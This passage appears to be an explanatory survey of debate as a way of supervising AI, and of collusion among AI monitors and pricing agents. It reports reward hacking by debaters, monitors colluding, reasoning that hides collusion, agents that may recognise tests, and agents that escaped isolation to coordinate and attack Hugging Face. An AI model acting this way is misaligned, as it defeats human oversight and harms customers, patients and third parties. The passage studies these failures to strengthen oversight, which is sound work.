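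Suppose A divides the network into 1,000 districts and falsely claims that none has a leak. B gives each district a 99.9% chance of being sound. To win, A has to show that one of these figures is wrong, but A doesn't know where the leak is. B can therefore defeat the claim without finding the leak.

B can do the same when nothing leaks. A is then right about every district but can't prove B wrong about any of them, because the difference between 99.9% and 100% is too small. The method therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. For example, suppose A claims only that most districts are sound, and nearly all of them are. B can then defeat the claim only by giving many districts probabilities that are much too low, which A can expose.

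Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even an obfuscating one, without much more computing power. When no stable argument exists, prover-estimator debate rejects true claims as well as false ones. They defend this by arguing that people should be suspicious of arguments that depend on combining many imprecise judgments exactly. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this robust, or by arguments small enough to search. If they are right, prover-estimator debate would be safe but not very useful for those decisions.

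An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the researchers later found and corrected the error. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the honest strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained AI systems on the game, and the systems exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the procedure. B either shows that A's argument is too fragile, which wins the debate, or picks one of A's smaller claims to dispute. Suppose A says an assumption is justified because 66 of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If fewer than half actually do, at least 17 of the 66 must be false, so a random pick from the 66 has at least a one in four chance of being false. If A says that 50 of the 99 support it, a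 single false paper could overturn the majority, and B can object that the argument is too fragile.

If each paper's claim rests on 99 others, and each of those on 99 more, B has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. About 190 debates would then catch a dishonest A 95% of the time, even though there are nearly a million claims at the bottom. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it uses human judges only for their verdicts. To handle more fragile arguments, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how people reach those verdicts.

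### Debates about a hidden text

Early experiments imitated the gap between experts and judges by letting only the debaters read a text. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), short debates of one or two turns between people hadn't significantly improved judges' accuracy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and let them show the judge verified quotations. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%. But the quotations gave the judges access to parts of the text, so these gains don't show that debate helps a judge who lacks ability.

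Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added mathematics, coding, logic and other subjects, for a total of nine tasks. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Debate did better on every task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. They also compared debate with judges answering the questions alone. Debate helped when the text was hidden from the judge, though less than letting the judge read it. On the other tasks it helped little or not at all.

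When the AI systems chose which answer to defend, judges in consultancy found wrong choices just as convincing as right ones. In debate, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices, though slightly worse at accepting right ones.

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic because the debaters hadn't been trained to debate, and the judges' training had probably prepared them to answer questions more than to weigh arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested the effect of training debaters on hidden texts and found a 4-point rise in judges' accuracy. Julian Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this work also used a better-calibrated judge, because the AI judge in an earlier experiment had believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

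### Judges who see everything but understand less

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, hid nothing from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

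| Task | Debaters, and share they solve alone | Judge, and share it solves alone | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

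The two smallest changes could easily be due to chance. In those two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, even though it was better at solving the problems. The judges also checked fewer claims once a critic had spoken, and treated its opinion as testimony. Where debate helped, the critic gave the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program failed. Five pairings are too few to prove that these factors explain why debate helped in some pairings and not others. But before relying on a debate, a principal can test whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether it gives the judge something to check.

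Removing the rebuttals, which reduced the debate to a single critique, made no measurable difference. A principal could therefore get the same benefit by asking for only a solution, one criticism and a verdict.

Cooperation sometimes works better than argument. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreements step by step and the judge assessed the result. With the weakest judge, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average, but with two stronger judges debate won by 3.7% and 2.8%. These results come from a single pair of AI systems. An agreed answer may well be easier for a weak judge to follow, but the judge then depends on the two systems not making the same mistake.

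People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. Irving and colleagues had worried that human judges would believe whatever they wanted to hear. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of a group that had a single consultant instead fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the debate group started lower, the 9-point difference in final accuracy is a more cautious estimate of the benefit than the 16-point rise.

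Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Both could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had much less room to help them than it had with people. But most other set-ups with AI judges didn't show gains like the human judges' either. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, whereas panels of AI judges didn't significantly improve. When similar AI judges discussed their verdicts, correct minorities switched to the majority's verdict more often than incorrect ones did.

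### Training on the verdict

A debater trained on a judge's verdicts learns whatever wins, including ways to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured reward hacking in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on mathematics problems with known answers and used the answers only to check the results. The model solved problems in role A and criticised solutions in role B. A weaker judge, which didn't change during training, voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured A, A's reward was 0.75 and B's was 0.25.

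Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even though its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the missing critic. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The stability of debate matters more than the 2-point gain, because a principal who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so when to stop training.

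The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to limit criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, which also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference in the end, because it received more reward for attacking them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from A's solution. Letting A reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

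Debate can therefore improve the answers while making the verdicts worse. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues found this in a similar experiment, where the model got better at mathematics while its critic learned to win with spurious objections. The model can still improve if sound solutions are the hardest to attack, even when the judge rejects too many of them.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and criticisms and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more persuasive but less accurate. Adding a critic solved this problem, but selecting the most damaging criticisms didn't measurably improve results further. On formal proofs, letting the solver reply to the critic reduced accuracy.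 In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, by contrast, critics that didn't train alongside the solver didn't help. Arcadia's main tests used only 28 questions and much milder selection than a long training run. A fixed critic may be good enough until the solver learns to exploit its weaknesses.

Kenton and colleagues argue that earlier experiments found little because the main benefit of debate emerges during training. However, one of their own tests is evidence against the hope that truth has a natural advantage. They used the correct answers to train B in two ways. B learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. They also concede that a judge may find it much harder to distinguish sound reasoning from persuasion on questions without a clear answer.

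### When both debaters believe the same falsehood

A debater can't expose a mistake that it doesn't recognise. If both debaters believe the same wrong answer and are free to choose which answer to defend, both will give it, and the judge will have no disagreement to examine. If the rules assign them opposite answers, one has to defend the correct answer without knowing why it is correct. The prize for winning gives each debater a reason to look for mistakes, as it does for Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates, but two copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge. Models from different companies also share many mistakes.

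Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge should reward a debater who shows that a question can't be settled. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges gave probabilities, so a confusing debate could leave them unsure instead of confidently wrong. Both precautions help when at least one debater has doubts. But two debaters trained on the same forensic textbooks could argue about whose teeth made a bite mark without either questioning whether skin accurately records the shape of teeth.

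## AI systems that monitor each other

A debater gains by exposing its opponent's mistakes, but an AI system that checks another's work may have no such motive, especially if both belong to the same team. Economists' remedies for collusion mostly assume that experts respond to the rewards they are offered, have separate interests, can't communicate in secret and don't deal with each other too often. AI systems fit these assumptions better than people do in some ways and much worse in others.

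### What an AI monitor has to gain

Suppose a company uses one AI system, the coder, to write payment software and another, the monitor, to look for faults. In the earlier pump example, the regulator could outbid a bribe by paying its inspector £60,000, but an AI monitor has no use for money. Its developer rewards it in training by adjusting the model to make behaviour that scored well more likely. Once the monitor is at work, its scores usually no longer change the model. A promised bonus may still influence it, but only because of how it learned to treat such promises, so the company has to test whether it does.

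The coder has the same difficulty offering a bribe, but it can return a favour if the two systems sometimes swap roles. They may not need favours to collude if the company scores both on finishing the software on time, since reporting a fault then lowers the monitor's score as much as the coder's. A developer can separate their interests by scoring the monitor only on the faults it finds and the false alarms it raises. Employers have less control over the interests of human inspectors, who have their own friendships and career plans.

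Human inspectors who work together for years can repay favours and punish betrayals. An AI system often starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, so it can do neither unless it has notes or files from them. But it may have practised many similar tasks in training, and it can keep a habit of not challenging a partner's work without remembering how the habit began.

### Copies of one model

The cheapest monitor is often a second copy of the coder, but using one undermines the earlier scheme that set two inspectors against each other. In that scheme, each inspector received £30,000 if both stayed silent and nothing if both reported. Two copies with the same information will tend to make the same choice, so a copy that takes this into account compares only those two outcomes and prefers silence. To get the copies to report, the principal would have to pay each one more than £30,000 when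 both report, as it would if the inspectors had secretly agreed to act as one.

Copies can also fail together without reasoning about each other at all. Suppose each of twenty monitors has a 5% chance of reporting a certain kind of fault:

| Monitors | Chance that at least one reports |
|---|---|
| Twenty that decide independently | 64% |
| Five copies each of four independent models | 19% |
| Twenty copies that always decide alike | 5% |

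Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they may have different instructions and their answers vary at random. Their errors also tend to be correlated, so they often miss the same faults.

### Would capable systems collude?

Some AI researchers expect systems much more capable than people to collude against their overseers, which would make it pointless to use one to check another. The engineer Eric Drexler disputes this in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts an argument from his earlier report on superintelligence. He argues that collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows and as their knowledge and tasks become more varied. If several critics examine an answer, any one of them can expose a deception. Designers can also limit which systems exchange messages, and can have each system answer every question without memory of earlier exchanges, so that it cannot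 reciprocate past cooperation.

Drexler thinks good engineering would favour these conditions anyway, because several different systems produce better proposals than one, and a system that keeps no memory gives more consistent results. He claims only that people can build groups of systems that won't collude, so finding one group that does collude wouldn't refute him.

Critics answer that AI systems far more capable than people will notice when they can all gain by cooperating. In a hypothetical case, two systems have different goals. If they expose each other, their overseers shut both down and neither achieves anything. If both keep quiet, each has an even chance of getting its way later, so silence is better for both. The critics add that such systems might not need to exchange messages, because each could predict what the other would do and cooperate if it expected cooperation in return.

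Giving AI systems directly opposed rewards would remove their shared gain from colluding. In a debate, one side's win is the other's loss, so no secret agreement can improve both scores. But if both debaters also want something outside the debate, such as to avoid being shut down, they share an interest again. Critics doubt that anyone could give two advanced systems exactly opposite goals.

Drexler's design deals well with the kinds of collusion that economists have studied most. Systems without memory can't punish one that breaks a collusive agreement, and systems that can't exchange messages will have difficulty arranging a side contract. Coordinating by prediction requires neither memory nor messages, but each system needs a lot of information about the others, which is harder to get when the systems are diverse. Drexler's argument is weakest for a debate between two copies of one model,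 which has few participants, no diversity and a free exchange of messages. Companies also have reasons to depart from Drexler's conditions. Agents that spend days on a project need memory and shared files, and using one model is simpler than combining several.

### Pricing agents

Nobody can yet run the experiment that would settle the dispute, but researchers can test whether current AI systems coordinate at someone else's expense. Markets are useful for these tests because economists can calculate both the competitive price and the monopoly price.

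In 2020, Calvano and three colleagues had simple learning programs set prices for competing firms. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price has been and chooses the best one more and more often. They learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating or being told to collude. However, they started by choosing prices at random, which few companies would tolerate in a real market.

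Language models can price sensibly from the start. Fish and two colleagues found in 2024 that agents based on GPT-4 also kept prices high when told only to maximise profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that small changes in the instructions affected how high prices went. The agents' written plans suggested they avoided price cuts partly to prevent retaliation.

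In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several of the differences that Drexler relies on. Most of their agents were copies of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
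| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals, information and type of program all lowered prices, as Drexler would expect. A difference in size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. A company that has a small model monitor a large one from the same family therefore shouldn't count on the difference in size to prevent collusion. Adding agents lowered prices only once there were at least four.

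### High prices without a cartel

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a cartel also needs its members to punish cheating. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for such punishment. They copied a running market, including the random numbers the agents would draw, and forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period. Any later difference between the two markets came mainly from the cut. If both agents had been charging 1.81 and the cheat dropped to 1.63, a rival that also dropped to 1.63 matched the whole cut. A rival maximizing only its current profit would have matched between 29% and 44% of it.

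When a rival cheated by cutting its price, Q-learning programs cut theirs by 1.3 times as much, and cheating was unprofitable. Language models rarely responded this way. Of nine that the researchers tested in the pricing game without further training, only one punished cheating. Others seemed to charge high prices because they misjudged the market. Some charged similar figures even when the researchers changed the currency to make every sum ten times as large.

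Tran and Yu also trained small models to set prices. A model that trained against copies of itself learned to ignore its rival and add a fixed markup to its costs, which brought prices close to the competitive level. A model that trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high but never to punish price cuts. A model that trained against a rival that kept undercutting it learned to match the cuts. When the researchers paired each of the last two models with a copy of itself, both pairs earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. Only the pair that had learned to match cuts could punish a cheat, and this happened in only four of nine training runs.

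Keppo and colleagues rightly argue that high prices hurt customers whatever the cause, but the cause matters to a principal who wants to lower them. An agent that undercuts its rivals can profit if they don't retaliate, which may be enough to restore competition, but it will lose money if they do. Neither result helps much if an agent charges too much because it has misread the market.

Drexler's restriction on memory would prevent advanced systems from punishing a cheat, but a habit learned in training could still keep prices high. Few of the models tested punished a cheat, so they are poor evidence that AI systems already coordinate as cleverly as the critics fear.

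### Reading the agents' reasoning

An overseer might hope to find evidence of collusion in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared what nine models wrote with how they set prices. The most collusive model accurately reported its cooperative intentions but inaccurately described how it set its prices. The model that described its decisions most accurately also charged more than the competitive price.

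In *Position*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) changed a small reasoning model's behaviour without changing its instructions. They adjusted its internal activity as it wrote, which moved its prices from nearly competitive to highly collusive. A second model read the written reasoning and estimated how likely it was that the first was colluding, but its average estimate stayed between 32% and 34% throughout. Six other judge models couldn't track the change either. The intervention was artificial, so the result doesn't show how often written reasoning and behaviour differ in ordinary use.

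### Agents that were meant to be isolated

An incident in July 2026 tested the assumption that designers can keep AI systems from communicating. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

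Many of the agents had flawed tasks that nobody could solve legitimately, so they worked together on other ways to get a passing score. Some put their own task at risk by running experiments to gather information for what they called the "collective". Individual scores were supposed to give each agent its own interest, but the agents still helped each other, partly because some of them already expected to fail and had little to lose.

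Most of them were also copies of the same model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that one internal model was the main one involved and that a second accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

The incident supports the critics' doubts about isolation and about copies. It is weaker evidence that agents can coordinate without communicating, because these agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files and still sometimes fell into conflict. Nobody had given them the job of monitoring and reporting each other, so the incident doesn't show what an agent trained for that job would have done. METR also cautions that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable.

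### Teams in which nobody checks

Monitoring can also fail when no agent gains anything by staying silent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

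The instructions required a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and spent no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 patients in the test had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average to $1,445 even if the program treated no one else. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients, half of those who needed it, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

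Teams gave up more sepsis detection than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this largely to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Members of a team were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so to notice that it would miss patients. If they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. The researchers then calculated how much of each improvement over the ordinary team remained after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it:

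| Change from the ordinary team | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent does everything | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 | 74% |
| One coder leads on safety | 26 | 76% |
| Manager writes a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 62% |

(The figures are averages over all five models. The improvement from group chat was not statistically significant.)

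Reviewing the coders' work didn't reliably help, whether the researchers gave each coder a dedicated reviewer, had the coders review one another or had the manager review everything. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. A likely reason is that a reviewer who approves one module at a time can still leave responsibility for the finished program to somebody else. The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it. This resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for giving each advocate a single job.

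The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. The researchers didn't randomly assign agents to test or not to test, so something else may have improved the runs with more testing. The AI model that classified the agents' behaviour was also given the outcome of each run. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams again did worse, but differences in checking consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

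### Sanctions, confessions and rotation for AI systems

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the methods people use against collusion and suggests a version of each for AI. Most of these proposals have not been tested on capable systems, and some depend on conditions that AI agents don't meet.

Fines become lower scores. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning programs lost points for charging more than the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. Those programs learned from every penalty. Riemer and colleagues tried warnings and fines on a small language model that had finished training, in a market where each unit cost $1:

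| Treatment | Average price | Share of a monopolist's extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | 0% |
| Told to maximise profit | $1.67 | 44% |
| Also told that its behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 28% |
| Told to maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% |
| Fined by an AI "warden" | $1.64 | 39% |
| Internal activity adjusted towards competition | $1.49 | 1% |

Fines made no clear difference. The warden was the same model in another role, and its fines were usually only a few per cent of profit, so this was a weak test of penalties in general. Telling the agents to avoid collusion raised the price and lowered their profits, which looks more like confusion than a successful cartel. The same instruction worked better with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model.

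A ban is also harder to enforce against software than against a person. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can make a small change to a banned agent and release it under a new name. Punishing the right agent is also difficult, because investigators may not be able to trace a collusive outcome to any one system or training decision.

In 2023, Banerjee proposed an AI version of leniency for the first to confess. A platform promises to compensate the first agent to cut its price for lost revenue, but only if the others retaliate with cuts of their own. In theory, every agent then has an incentive to cut first, and the platform never has to pay. This could break up a cartel that depends on punishing price cuts, but it would do little about most of the language models in Tran and Yu's tests, which faced no threat of retaliation. Leniency for confessing also wouldn't help with an agent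 that overcharges out of habit, because it has nothing to confess.

Rewarding AI agents for reporting each other encourages staged collusion and false accusations, as it does with human inspectors. False accusations by AI agents may be harder to detect, because an agent's only evidence may be a summary that is hard to verify.

Rotating human inspectors works because a new inspector brings new loyalties, but replacing one copy of a model with another changes only what the old copy had stored in memory. Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating model versions as well as partners, and using models from different developers. They would also limit what agents can see and what they can say to each other, but this makes legitimate teamwork harder, and agents may find channels that the designers overlooked.

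A more basic problem for audits is telling coordination from similarity. Two agents with similar training may behave alike without either responding to the other. Idowu and colleagues recommend replaying events under changed conditions, which is essentially what Tran and Yu did with their forced price cut. Replaying gives auditors of AI systems an advantage over regulators of human cartels, who cannot rerun last year's market to see what would have happened if one company had cheated.

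### Certifying agents before use

Riemer and colleagues want regulators to require a certificate before reasoning agents make market decisions. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers couldn't train agents to pass them. Each agent would face copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors. The examiners would judge it by its prices and profits, regardless of its stated reasoning. Low profit alone wouldn't be enough to pass, so the confused agents that charged $1.90 would fail. Further training or new instructions would void the certificate.

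An agent might recognise the test and behave differently afterwards, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only under test conditions. Riemer and colleagues doubt that the agent's written reasoning would reveal this, so they suggest looking for signs in its internal activity instead. They haven't shown that this would work for certification.

Examiners could test AI monitors in a similar way by planting faults and pairing each monitor with copies of itself and with other models. They would have to test whole teams as well as single agents, using the tasks the team will actually do. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task, but the smallest on the news task, at 3 percentage points.
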